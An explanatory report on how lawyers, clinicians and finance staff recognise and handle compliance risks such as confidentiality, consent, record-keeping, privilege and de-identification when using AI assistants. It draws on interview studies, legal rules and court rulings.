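# How lawyers, clinicians and finance staff notice and handle compliance risks when using AI assistants

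## Professional duties and what happens to a prompt

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a tool built on a large language model that answers, drafts, summarises or acts on request. Lawyers, clinicians and finance staff use these assistants for work that statutes, professional codes and employers' policies already govern, and most of those rules are older than the tools. For example, an emergency physician late in a shift might be about to paste a patient's history into a public chatbot and ask for discharge instructions in plain language. *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Liability* (Schoolcraft, Meltzer and colleagues, 2026) works through much the same situation in its account of American health privacy law.

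Compliance risk is the chance that an act breaks a law, a professional rule or an employer's policy and brings sanctions or loss of reputation. Here the act is pasting the history into the chatbot, so the risk exists however good the answer is. If the chatbot returns a clumsy draft and she rewrites it, nobody has broken a rule. She may also feel uneasy about letting a machine read a stranger's history, even in a hospital whose lawyers have cleared the tool. That is an ethical worry, perhaps a good one, but no rule covers it. A compliance boundary is the point in a task at which the next step would break a law, rule or policy, or would need permission, consent or a record. She reaches it just before she presses Enter.

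These categories overlap a little. A poor answer becomes a compliance matter once a professional puts her name to it. For example, according to Schoolcraft and colleagues, a clinician who inserts a generated draft into a patient's notes must check it and sign it as her own work.

### Medicine

In the United States, the main law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule protects health information that could identify a patient, and lists 18 identifiers, from names and dates to device serial numbers and full-face photographs. A hospital may use this information for treatment without asking the patient, but passing it to an outside vendor requires a business associate agreement, a contract that extends HIPAA's privacy and security duties to the vendor. An ordinary chatbot account does not include this contract. Schoolcraft and colleagues argue that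 pasting patient information into the chatbot can therefore count as an unauthorised disclosure, whether or not the provider stores the text or anyone looks at it. Deleting the chat afterwards does not make the disclosure lawful.

The hospital is mostly responsible for the response. It must treat the disclosure as a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the data were compromised. The assessment considers what the data were, who received them, whether anyone viewed them and what the hospital did to limit the damage. If a breach affects more than 500 people, the hospital has 60 days to report it to the Department of Health and Human Services. A physician who acted in good faith is more likely to face consequences from her employer, ranging from retraining to dismissal, than from a court. State law can add further liability, as in Washington, which allows patients to sue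 over negligent disclosures that fall below the federal threshold for reporting.

Schoolcraft and colleagues report that 66% of US physicians use AI tools in practice and that only about 23% of health systems have business associate agreements for outside AI products. These figures suggest that many physicians work in places without such an agreement. They don't measure how often physicians break the law by pasting information into these tools, because the first is a share of physicians and the second is a share of health systems. Even where an agreement exists, most hospitals also require their own approval before a tool may be used with patient data.

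In November 2026, the department issued a final rule changing the Privacy Rule, almost six years after proposing it. Alder (2026), in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, says the changes aim to improve coordination of care and strengthen patients' rights over their own information. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, adds that patients will get their records faster. Schoolcraft and colleagues published their account of vendor contracts in January, so a hospital that relies on it should check it against the new text.

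In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets similar rules but covers all personal data, so it binds law firms and banks as well as hospitals. It puts health data in a special category that needs an extra justification to process. An employer that has a provider process personal data on its behalf must have a contract saying what the provider may do with the data, and sending the data outside the EU requires a separate legal ground.

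European clinicians face a further rule with no close parallel in law or finance. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software meant for diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment is a medical device and must pass a conformity assessment before clinical use. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, point out that ChatGPT and similar general tools have not passed one, and conclude that a physician who uses such a tool for clinical reasoning acts without regulatory authorisation, whatever her hospital's position. That conclusion may be too strong, because the regulation defines a device by the purpose its manufacturer intends, and the makers of general chatbots do not market them as diagnostic devices. Its duties therefore fall first on manufacturers and apply only awkwardly to a doctor who repurposes a product. Still, nobody has assessed these tools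 for clinical use. The rule also applies when a prompt contains no patient data, though Petersson and colleagues accept that it does not cover administrative uses or personal study.

### Law

American lawyers must follow their own state's conduct rules, which are mostly based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under the duty of confidentiality, lawyers may not reveal information about a client's matter without consent. The duty of competence now includes knowing the benefits and risks of the technology they use. Senior lawyers must supervise, and are answerable for, juniors, non-lawyer staff and outside services. Under the duty of candour, lawyers may not make false statements to a court, such as citing an invented case in a brief.

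The association applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion binds nobody directly, but state guidance keeps citing it. It requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and to check its output as much as the tool and the task warrant. They may check less if their earlier tests of the tool gave them good reason to trust it. Before entering case information into a tool that learns from its inputs, a lawyer must get the client's informed consent, and boilerplate in the engagement letter is not enough. But according to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), nobody has gathered the evidence a lawyer would need to know a tool's limits: how often it fails at a given legal task, how badly, and how likely a reader is to notice.

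The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* says that AI creates no new duties and treats it as a new setting for existing ones. Colorado took the same view in January 2026, when it became the first state to write AI into its ethics rules. The amendments state that technology does not diminish lawyers' responsibilities, and they list ten existing rules that may apply to AI use. Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) sets them out in full.

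California's Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is more specific. It forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and requires them to take reasonable steps to verify its output. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that lawyers must also keep confidential, personally identifying and other nonpublic information out of generative AI systems, and it gives no exception. However, the bill's wording as quoted before the signing by Captain Compliance, a compliance vendor, contains an exception tied to access to the input. A flat ban would cover a firm's own contracted system, while an exception of that sort could allow one. The law firm Holland & Knight, whose alert Carolino reports, suggests only that the clause might rule out some public consumer tools, which is consistent with an exception but doesn't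 confirm it.

A separate proposal, the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would put a similar idea into the state's ethics rules. A lawyer would "reveal" information by exposing it to an AI tool if doing so created a substantial risk that the information would be used in a way inconsistent with confidentiality. To judge the risk, the lawyer would consider whether the provider retains the data or trains on it, how the provider secures it and who else might get access. Public comment closed in August 2026.

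New York's courts adopted a policy on AI-assisted filings that took effect in June 2026. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include separate guidelines on recording and transcribing conversations and on systems with authority to act. The rules are a patchwork, and a New York City Bar committee has called for a national framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

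### Finance

Financial regulation applies more to firms than to individuals, and the relevant rules contain little about AI. The first concern is client confidentiality, and in the United States the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-P requires brokers and investment advisers to safeguard customer information.

Inside information is non-public information that would probably move the price of a security if it became public. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits people from disclosing it outside the normal exercise of their work, and American law requires brokers and advisers to maintain policies against its misuse. An analyst who pastes the draft terms of a takeover into a chatbot may have a serious problem even if the prompt contains no personal data. Removing a patient's name from a prompt gives the patient some protection, but removing the analyst's name does not help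 here, and removing the companies' names may not help much if the deal is recognisable from its terms.

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years. Since 2021, American regulators have fined financial firms more than two billion dollars because staff did business over personal phones and messaging apps that the firms did not archive. A prompt to a chatbot is less clearly a business communication than a text message to a client is, but the chatbot's answer surely becomes one if a broker forwards it to a client.

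Supervision also depends on records, so a firm can hardly supervise prompts that its staff type into accounts it cannot see. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires firms to run a system for supervising their staff. In June 2024 it reminded members, in Regulatory Notice 24-09, that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

### From keyboard to provider

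When the physician presses Enter, the text leaves the hospital. Encryption protects it on the way, but the provider's servers have to decrypt it for the model to process it. Under HIPAA, the disclosure has now happened, though the later steps affect how much harm can follow.

The provider usually stores the conversation so that the user can return to it, and keeps logs to detect misuse. Under the consumer terms that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced in August 2025, the company keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them, and otherwise applies a 30-day retention period. A provider may also have to keep chats that users have deleted. In May 2025, a federal court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve such chats, and the obligation lasted until that September. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise.

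Providers commonly reserve the right to have staff read stored conversations that automated filters flag as possible misuse or that users submit as feedback. Most conversations are never read by a person, but users cannot tell which ones are.

The last step, if it happens at all, is training. A provider that trains on conversations adjusts the model's internal weights to fit them, and the model can sometimes reproduce an unusual passage later. Schoolcraft and colleagues put the chance of exposing patient information at 0.01% to 0.1% for a typical prompt and at 1% to 3% for repeated, detailed input that identifies the patient. Developers publish no measured rates, so they extrapolated these figures and deliberately set them high. The higher risk for the second kind of input is plausible, since rare details and repetition both increase exposure, but the percentages are not reliable enough for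 planning.

What happens to a prompt depends largely on the type of account. A consumer account, whether free or paid, is one that a person opens alone under the provider's public terms. A setting that the user may never have looked at usually determines whether the provider trains on the chats. With an enterprise account, a contract between the employer and the provider limits how the provider keeps and uses data. Providers generally do not train on the employer's data by default under these contracts, and the employer can often set the retention period and keep its own logs. The employer may still need a further agreement for particular kinds of data, such as health information covered by HIPAA.

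Many specialist products, such as tools that draft clinic notes from recorded consultations, run on a general model from another company, so the prompt passes through two providers and the contracts have to cover both. Some assistants are now built into software that a firm already uses, with features that nobody can switch off. For such cases, the IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, points to enterprise-type safeguards as a partial substitute for offering clients an opt-out.

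A February 2026 ruling shows that an AI provider's terms can affect whether a user's chats are privileged. In *United States v. Heppner*, a former finance executive facing fraud charges had used Claude, without direction from his lawyers, to think through his legal exposure. He later gave the chats to his lawyers and claimed attorney-client privilege, the protection that keeps a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of evidence. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim. McGuireWoods' *When AI Isn't Privileged* (2026) notes that he relied in part on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to collect inputs, train on them and disclose data to government authorities. It also notes that the opinion leaves open what would happen if a lawyer directed the use of a secure enterprise tool.

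Lawfare objects to giving a privacy policy so much weight. Law firms keep privileged documents on other companies' cloud servers without losing privilege, provided the vendor takes reasonable care, and Lawfare sees no reason to treat a chatbot differently. Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant’s Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool* notes that the court did not consider a user's option to refuse training. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* treats the ruling as a wider warning, because the privacy terms of several products sold for "business" or "enterprise" use give no more legal protection than the consumer terms at issue in the case. This is one trial judge's decision about a defendant acting on his own, and other courts may well disagree, but whatever they decide, an "enterprise" label gives no protection unless the contract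 provides it.

### Five kinds of risk

The duties differ between professions, but the ways of breaching them with an AI assistant fall into five kinds.

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Protected information reaches someone with no right to it | An analyst pastes unannounced takeover terms into a consumer account |
| Unreliable output | A professional relies on a false or incomplete answer where a duty of competence or candour applies | A lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case |
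| Missing consent or notice | Nobody asks or tells a person who had a right to agree or to know | A lawyer enters a client's case into a tool that learns from its inputs, without the client's informed consent |
| Missing records | The employer cannot later show what staff sent, received or relied on | A broker drafts messages to clients in a personal account that the firm does not archive |
| Use of an unapproved tool | Staff use a tool that the employer has not vetted and permitted for that work | A physician asks a public chatbot for a differential diagnosis and gives no patient details |

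A single act can fall under several of these. When the emergency physician pastes text into the assistant, she makes a disclosure and probably also uses an unapproved tool. If she copies the draft into the chart without reading it, she adds the risk of unreliable output. If the draft shaped the patient's care and she doesn't document it, the record is also incomplete, because Schoolcraft and colleagues recommend documenting AI output that materially informs care.

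These problems also need separate remedies. A business associate agreement and the hospital's approval would deal with the disclosure and the unapproved tool, but would not make the discharge instructions more accurate. New York's court system makes this distinction explicit for its judges and staff. Williams explains that its approval of an AI tool means the product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task.

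## Which compliance risks professionals notice and which they miss

A professional can feel uneasy about using an AI assistant without knowing which rule applies, or know the rule and still misjudge the risk. An emergency physician might hesitate before pasting a patient's history into a chatbot without knowing that HIPAA requires a contract with the chatbot's provider and that her hospital has none. Even if she knows this, to judge the risk she also needs to know where the text goes, who keeps it and for how long, whether the details left in it could still identify the patient, and what her hospital does when it finds out. She may know HIPAA well and still believe, wrongly, that deleting the chat undoes the disclosure.

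Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which are good at showing what makes professionals uneasy. They show less about whether professionals know the rules, and very little about whether they judge the risks correctly, because interviewers seldom check the answers against the AI account's terms or the wording of the law. It is also hard to tell why an interviewee didn't mention a risk, since they may have missed it, taken it for granted or run out of time.

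### Interviews with 24 professionals

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *I Always Felt that Something Was Wrong*, asked 24 professionals in eight sectors how they follow the rules when they use language models for written work. The researchers chose fields with strict rules because they expected problems to be clearest there. They recruited by word of mouth and required at least three years' experience. Every participant had already used an assistant at work, such as the Chinese chatbot Kimi. The researchers interviewed each participant in Chinese for 45 to 60 minutes and translated the transcripts into English.

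Before each interview, the interviewers explained how language models work and defined compliance as following laws, rules and standards. They also asked directly about privacy, security and sensitive data. This made the answers easier to compare, but it probably made participants seem more alert to risks than they are on an ordinary workday.

Only 13 of the 24 participants worked in law, health or finance-related jobs. Four were lawyers or court clerks, two of each. The findings about medicine rest on two people, a surgeon and a nurse. The other seven worked in what the paper calls commerce: an auditor, an IT auditor, an accounting manager, a tax adviser, a financial analyst, a trader and an actuary. The remaining eleven participants were academics, public servants, software staff and people in media and the creative industries. According to the paper's table of participants, none of the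 13 had more than a basic knowledge of AI, and six, including both clinicians, had none.

*Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (Hu, Yao and Lu, 2025) is a shorter paper that appears to describe the same interviews, but it gives some participants different occupations. In the short paper, P4 is a corporate counsel, P5 an analyst and P12 a management consultant. In the long paper's table, P4 is a public servant, P5 a surgeon and P12 a user-experience designer. The long paper is the better guide because it gives every participant's age, degree and occupation, and P5's doctorate in medicine fits a surgeon. It also has errors, though. For example, an appendix attributes to one of the lawyers a worry about experimental results that the main text quotes from a research chemist. Only the short paper gives dates for the study, with recruitment running from July to September 2024. The interviews probably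 took place in those months or shortly afterwards, since the long paper first appeared that November.

Participants described three kinds of risk: leaks, problems with intellectual property and unreliable output. Leaks were a primary concern in every sector. One lawyer said that leaking client information was "tantamount to professional suicide". Lawyers feared that a provider would pass confidential information to third parties or train a model on it, and participants in medicine had much the same concerns. Participants in finance also worried about trade secrets and information that could move a share price, since entering the latter into an assistant might break insider trading rules. A lecturer worried about "hint information", her term for small details in a prompt from which others could work out the rest.

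The people who worried about intellectual property were mainly writers, journalists and academics. An online writer avoided AI fiction tools because readers might accuse her of plagiarism and her platform might dock her pay. Hu and colleagues list a similar risk for legal documents, but the lawyers and clerks they quote don't mention it.

Unreliable output worried people in all the professions that depend on precision. One lawyer expected clients to question him and peers to ridicule him if he relied on false information from a chatbot. Hu and colleagues define compliance risk widely enough to include this kind of damage to reputation, although ridicule alone breaks no rule. The lawyer would have a compliance problem if the false information reached a court, as invented citations have.

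Participants were less sure about the rules, and eleven could not tell how existing ones applied to language models. The financial analyst's employer, for example, forbids staff to store data on Baidu's cloud drive, or to upload meeting records to Tencent's conferencing service from a non-company account. She knows that using the upload feature would break the rule, but she saw no equivalent button in a chatbot, because "you're just conversationally communicating". The trader did not know whether the mosaic theory applied to this kind of service. Under that theory, an analyst may combine public information with minor non-public details to reach a conclusion that matters to investors, without committing insider trading.

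Both knew their own field's rules well but were stuck because their employers and teachers had explained those rules through particular products and actions, none of which resembled a chat window. More training in the rules themselves would probably not have helped much.

Thirteen participants did not know which precautions to take because they could not see what happened to their data. These are not the same 13 people as the participants in law, health and finance, and the paper does not break the figure down by profession. "I don't know where the input will go or who will see it," a journalist said. Before using any software, one court clerk read the user agreement to find out where her data would go, who could see it and whether the provider could protect it. Few people do this, and Hu and colleagues point out that the agreements are long and hard to understand.

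Participants knew more about the penalties for a breach than about how to recognise one. Nine mentioned losing a licence, eight mentioned fines and two mentioned prosecution. The trader said a heavy fine from China's securities regulator might lead to criminal penalties for managers and ruin a firm's reputation.

The study therefore gives good evidence that professionals are uneasy, some evidence that their knowledge of the rules is patchy, and almost no evidence about their judgement. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded perceptions and cannot say what the real risks were, so they recommend objective tests of professionals' knowledge.

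### Confidentiality in law, finance and medicine

Confidentiality also came first for American public defenders, who represent defendants unable to pay for a lawyer. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people between March 2025 and March 2026: one investigator and 16 current or former public defenders, six of them now law professors. The researchers contacted more than 150 lawyers directly but got few replies, partly because many public defenders cannot accept payment for taking part. People interested in the topic may therefore be over-represented. Even so, 59% of participants had not used AI for work.

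All 17 treated confidentiality as their foremost concern. They said they would never enter anything that identified a client into a system unless their office had formally approved it or it had passed a rigorous confidentiality check. Two also named a specific restriction that a general concern about privacy would not have revealed. Prosecutors sometimes hand over unredacted bank records, or warrants that identify confidential informants, under protective orders that forbid taking the material out of the office or putting it into an AI system, even for transcription. A defender could break such an order by using a tool that her office had cleared and that she felt comfortable using.

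Participants wanted a tool that keeps everything inside the office, which one of them called a "closed universe", and they tended to regard products sold to law firms as safer than ChatGPT. Three already used commercial tools to review evidence. Cheong and colleagues are less confident about these products. If a specialist tool runs on a model that Microsoft or OpenAI hosts, it is unclear whether the data stays inside the office, and a defender's office has no public benchmark for auditing the vendor's promises. The participants had good reason to be uneasy about public chatbots, but they may have trusted the alternatives too much, though nobody in the study checked the contracts.

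*Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (Swoopes, Gu and Glassman, 2025) found the same priority in a more commercial setting. Its 22 interviewees were legal professionals from several countries, including general counsel, associates, academics and a few retired people, with an average of 16.5 years in the profession. Twenty of them used commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. The interviewees named data protection as the main condition for adopting a new tool, and several wanted guarantees that the data would stay in an acceptable jurisdiction and that the provider would not train on it.

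Some participants noticed less obvious risks. One pointed out that a leak could expose how a company negotiates as well as what its documents say. Another worried about liability from a tool's cached answers. A third thought an always-on assistant built into everyday software was riskier than one people open deliberately, because it might go wrong in a way that was hard to detect. Only one participant, a self-described fan of AI, had no worries to add. Swoopes and colleagues also mention this person among the users of custom-built tools, so the confidence may have had some basis.

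Kooij interviewed 18 people at nine Dutch banks, insurers and pension funds for *Overcoming the Barriers to Large Language Model (LLM) Adoption*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Most worked in privacy, risk or data roles and advised on whether to adopt language models, and half did not use the models in their own work. Their position is therefore closer to that of the people who write the rules than to that of the staff who have to follow them.

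When interviewees described the risks to employees who use these tools at work, they most often mentioned exposing sensitive data (14% of mentions), followed by a lack of checking and too much reliance on the tool (12% each). These percentages count mentions rather than people, so more than one in seven interviewees may have been concerned about data. Breaking a regulation was not among the five most common answers. That is striking in a group with so many privacy and risk officers, but they may have named the event that would cause trouble, such as sensitive data going into a prompt, without stating the rule it would break. Kooij also warns that some interviewees may not have understood language models well.

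The fintech staff interviewed for *AI in Money Matters* (Tchatchoua and Harper, 2025) were much less worried about privacy because, as one put it, customers' data would remain "in private networks with no access to the outside world". They were cautious about ChatGPT mostly because of possible errors and unclear regulation. There were only six interviewees, all men living in Denmark or the United Kingdom and recruited through the researchers' social networks. Three worked at start-ups, and one each at a bank, a wealth manager and a venture capital firm.

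That reassurance does not extend to details that an employee types into a public chatbot while drafting a letter, because a private network protects only what the firm keeps inside it. One interviewee already used ChatGPT to help write documents. All six firms wanted to develop their own version of ChatGPT to control the flow of data, which suggests that they did not regard the public version as safe for customer data. Tchatchoua and Harper do not report whether the firms had rules about entering such details into public chatbots.

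Five of the six also thought regulators needed to do more about language models. One complained that American legislators were too old to understand the technology. GDPR and FINRA's rules already cover much of what staff do with these tools, though existing rules leave room for doubt.

The largest body of material on clinicians comes from Atiku and Olakotan (2026), *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, which analysed 484 comments from 120 Reddit threads, posted between October 2020 and February 2026. The threads came from eight forums for doctors, nurses, medical students and health IT staff. They were about AI scribes (tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes) and letting patients read those notes. The forums are open and commenters use pseudonyms, so nobody can be sure that a given comment came from a clinician. Some of the people quoted describe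 themselves as patients or developers.

The commenters noticed a wide range of risks, and several knew the relevant rule exactly. One told colleagues in private practice not to use a scribe without a business associate agreement. Another observed that once a doctor signs a note, any invention in it "becomes your responsibility". Commenters also discussed how scribes pad notes with detail, which can lead a practice to bill for a more expensive service than it gave. Such billing, known as upcoding, can be a serious breach even when it is unintentional and the patient's privacy is intact.

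Other commenters were uneasy about practices that no rule clearly forbids. Some resented "training AI for free", or training their own replacements. One objected that a vendor's policy let it improve its product using de-identified patient data, meaning data stripped of details that point to a person. HIPAA generally doesn't apply to data that have been properly de-identified. The objection may be ethically sound, but a doctor who treated the practice as a HIPAA violation would be mistaken, unless the vendor had de-identified the data badly or its contract forbade the practice.

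Some errors were in the other direction. One commenter called Microsoft's scribe "fully HIPAA compliant" and, given the security of Microsoft's platform, "pretty airtight". A sound contract and good security address unauthorised disclosure, but they don't establish that the notes are accurate or that the patient has agreed to be recorded. Later comments in the same discussion raised both points.

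British general practitioners, by contrast, did not mention privacy in their written comments in a survey about generative AI. This does not necessarily mean that they do not care about it, since a doctor who takes confidentiality for granted has little reason to bring it up.

Part of the difference between these groups probably comes from how researchers asked the question. Hu and colleagues asked about privacy by name and heard a great deal about it. Swoopes and colleagues asked more generally about risks and sensitivities, and Kooij asked about the biggest risks, so their finding that data protection came first is stronger evidence that it was on people's minds. Atiku and Olakotan selected comments using search terms about note-taking tools, errors, proofreading and corrections. None of these terms favoured privacy, but it still emerged as a theme. Overall, confidentiality seems to be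 the risk that lawyers and finance staff think of first. The evidence for clinicians is mixed, and an employer shouldn't assume that doctors will think of privacy unprompted at work just because they discuss it readily when asked.

### Familiar tools and missing rules

Some participants in the study by Hu and colleagues felt no unease because the assistant resembled software they already used. One lawyer and her colleagues record conversations with the people involved in a case, then use the Chinese speech service iFlytek to transcribe the recordings and extract the main points. She said GPT served the same purpose, "so it is fine". The lecturer compared language models with the grammar checker Grammarly and asked whether most academic papers would need to be retracted if such tools broke the rules. A content creator asked how a chatbot differed from cloud storage.

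The comparison with older tools in these remarks is reasonable, because an online grammar checker, a transcription service and a cloud drive also send text to an outside company. Lawfare's criticism of the *Heppner* ruling rests on a similar comparison. Hu and colleagues are therefore only partly right to take the remarks as signs that people underestimate the risk because they do not see how language models differ from older tools. People go wrong when they assume that the older tool was permitted, or that permission for one product extends to the next. If nobody ever checked the transcription service, there is reason to check both it and GPT, because they are similar.

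The lawyer's case is the most instructive because she had also called a leak professional suicide. She cared about her clients, but she associated the danger with leaking, and transcription felt like paperwork. She also didn't mention whether the people in the recordings had agreed to let an outside company's software process their words. They may well have agreed, as the interviewers do not seem to have asked her about it, but consent matters enough that New York's bar guidelines treat it separately.

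She also believed that no uniform rules yet covered the technology in her industry. She said that without specific guidelines on which data she could use, "how it is used to get the job done is my freedom". According to the paper, statutes and ethical codes bind lawyers to strict confidentiality, and nothing in her account suggests that these duties lapse when the tool is new. A professional who concludes that she is free because there is no AI rule overlooks the rules that already exist. The eleven participants who could not see how existing rules applied were at least aware that some might.

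Colleagues, like familiar software, can lead people to overlook compliance risks. Four participants said they started using language models because people around them did, and overlooked compliance when doing so. A livestreamer said that everyone around her approved of the tool and that it wrote better than they did, so she paid no special attention to the regulations. Other people's use of a tool is weak evidence that it is safe, especially if they adopted it for the same reason.

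The livestreamer also thought that nobody could trace what she copied. She explained that she used only snippets of generated text, so "only my computer knows". This is probably wrong, because the provider usually keeps a copy too, sometimes even after the user deletes the chat. She may still be right that nobody will ever look, but a person in a regulated job needs to judge correctly both the chance of discovery and whether a record exists, since investigators start by looking for records.

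These examples don't show how common the errors are. Of the people quoted here, only the lawyer worked in one of the three professions. The others were a lecturer, a content creator and a livestreamer, who face lighter rules and have had less reason to learn about data handling. A surgeon or an actuary might reason the same way, but the study doesn't quote one doing so.

### Consent, records and privilege

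Professionals can easily picture a leak, but they may find it harder to notice that someone should have been asked or told, that a record is missing, or that a document has lost its legal protection, because nothing visible goes wrong at the time.

Atiku and Olakotan cite a thread in which a doctor was trying out a scribe called Abridge. Someone asked whether the patients knew about it and whether they needed to agree, and nobody answered. The paper takes this as evidence that such questions routinely go unanswered, but one thread is weak evidence, since people on Reddit leave questions unanswered for many reasons. In the same material, a commenter explained that local rules required the patient's consent before a scribe could be used, and predicted that more places would follow. Some clinicians clearly do know about consent, but the threads suggest that they share no settled view of when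 it is necessary. The law contributes to this, since some American states require everyone in a conversation to agree to a recording and others do not.

Finance staff can overlook the related duty to tell customers what happens to their data. The bank employee in Tchatchoua and Harper's study described using a language model to look for patterns in customers' behaviour, such as whether they were moving home or moving in with another customer, and how long they saved before buying a first house. He may have been describing fairly conventional data analysis rather than use of a language model. Either way, GDPR applies even inside the bank's own network, and the bank needs a legal basis for the analysis and must inform its customers. He is not reported to have raised either point. By contrast, the financial analyst in the study by Hu and colleagues said that customers might not know GPT was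 processing their data, and that somebody might have to answer for it.

Record-keeping came up mainly among people whose job is to check records. The IT auditor in the same study said that if a client's employees use ChatGPT, which is not official software, she cannot audit who had access to what in the usual way. Her colleague in financial auditing said that the work handbook had no method for auditing data in such cases, and that "maybe we'll only find out in the future" that something had gone wrong. Both were thinking about how to examine other people's use of AI.

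No one quoted in these interview studies worries that a prompt might be a record the firm has to keep, and missing records are not among the most common risks that Kooij's interviewees named. This omission is more telling than most because the interviewees included so many risk and privacy officers, and because regulators, at least in the United States, have punished financial firms heavily for failing to archive messages. A plausible explanation is that people who see chatbots as a danger to confidentiality want less of the conversation to survive. They may think deleting a chat is careful, even though it could be a further breach for a broker whose chats count as business communications.

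Clinicians are in a different position because the scribe's output goes straight into the medical record. The Reddit commenters accordingly wrote a lot about whether records were accurate. They described notes that attributed a patient's guess to the doctor, merged the illnesses of a husband and wife, or sounded plausible but were wrong. They wrote much less about whether a practice should keep the audio or the first draft, which would show how an error arose. One commenter mentioned in passing that most companies do not keep a transcript. Not keeping one protects privacy but also removes evidence that a doctor might need in a dispute over what the patient said.

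Privilege is perhaps the easiest protection to lose without noticing, because it can be lost without a leak in the ordinary sense. In *Heppner*, the privilege claim failed partly because of a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy about disclosure to government authorities. A user as careful as the court clerk who reads user agreements would have found that clause, but she would also have had to realise that a clause about the provider's rights could affect what a court would later let prosecutors see. Few people without legal training would make that connection.

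One public defender told Cheong and colleagues that defence strategy is among the most privileged information there is, and that she would not want to put it all into ChatGPT. The researchers warn that privilege may not cover data held by a vendor, and nor may the work-product protection for a lawyer's case preparation. Prosecutors or opposing parties could then obtain the data with a subpoena or a warrant. The researchers suggest using open models that run on the office's own computers, where they think the inputs and outputs would probably count as work product. This is a sensible inference from existing doctrine, but they cite no ruling that has tested it, and *Heppner* does not settle the question.

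The defenders were protecting their own prompts, but the chats in *Heppner* were the client's. Participants told Cheong and colleagues that clients now arrive with "a lot of different things that they've gotten out of ChatGPT", and that the lawyers then have to talk them out of it. The paper presents this as a difficulty in communicating with clients. All but the last weeks of interviews came before the ruling, so the participants had little reason to see it as anything worse. But a client who asks a chatbot for advice about a criminal charge will usually first describe what happened, and that description may now be available to prosecutors. A lawyer who corrects the advice without asking what the client typed would miss this more serious problem.

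## Disguising or withholding confidential details in prompts

Professionals who worry about leaks often keep using the assistant but change what they type. This is a workaround, a practice professionals devise to get work done when tools or rules do not fit it. Suppose the emergency physician's patient is Daniel Reyes, a 47-year-old bus driver. She could delete his name, give him a pseudonym, change his job to postman, or write only that he is a man in his forties. Each of these feels safer than pasting in his chart, but some protect him much more than others, and some make the assistant's answer worse.

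Hu and colleagues interviewed 24 professionals, 14 of whom said they intentionally misrepresented information in their prompts. Five used pseudonyms and four mixed fictional with factual details. Five limited how much detail they gave, but Hu and colleagues do not say whether these five were among the 14. In their shorter paper, Hu and colleagues counted deleting a real name as "intentional misleading", so the 14 probably include people who left details out without inventing any.

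The two people the paper quotes on this subject are academics protecting their own research. A chemist who used AI tools to rework his academic writing first removed keywords, experimental results and important arguments, in case other users found out about them. The lecturer who worried about "hint information" works in a small field, where she thought peers could easily find her original data. Nobody checked whether the disguises would have worked. Lawyers, clinicians and finance staff may well treat their clients' details in the same way, but the paper does not divide the figures above by profession.

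The American public defenders whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed were stricter and refused to enter anything that identified a client unless they had formal clearance. It is less clear what they would count as identifying. The prompt "my client, charged with robbing the only pharmacy on the island" contains no name, but anyone who reads the local paper could identify the client.

### Direct and indirect identifiers

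A direct identifier, such as a name, phone number or medical record number, identifies one person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as age, job or a rare diagnosis, identifies someone only when combined with other details. Using pseudonyms removes direct identifiers but not indirect ones.

Guidance from HHS, the department that enforces the American health privacy law HIPAA, describes two ways to de-identify a patient record. The guidance was last reviewed in February 2025. Once a record has been de-identified in either way, HIPAA doesn't stop a doctor from pasting it into any chatbot, which is why the workaround is so attractive.

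The first route, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 listed identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The hospital must remove the patient's town and every part of an admission date except the year. Initials count as part of a name, so "D.R., seen on 3 March" contains two identifiers. "Patient A" is allowed because the label isn't derived from information about the patient. The last item on the list covers any other unique number, code or characteristic, and HHS gives the example of a patient whose record describes him as the current president of the state university.

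Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains, alone or combined with other information. For example, a hospital that knew newspapers had covered a multiple birth would fail this test even if it removed all the listed identifiers from the record. But HHS defines actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge, and merely knowing of research on how to re-identify patients does not count.

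The other route, Expert Determination, requires someone with statistical expertise to find and document that there is only a very small risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone from the data and other reasonably available information. This suits a hospital releasing a dataset to researchers. A physician who wants discharge instructions from a chatbot won't hire a statistician first, so in practice she is relying, knowingly or not, on Safe Harbor.

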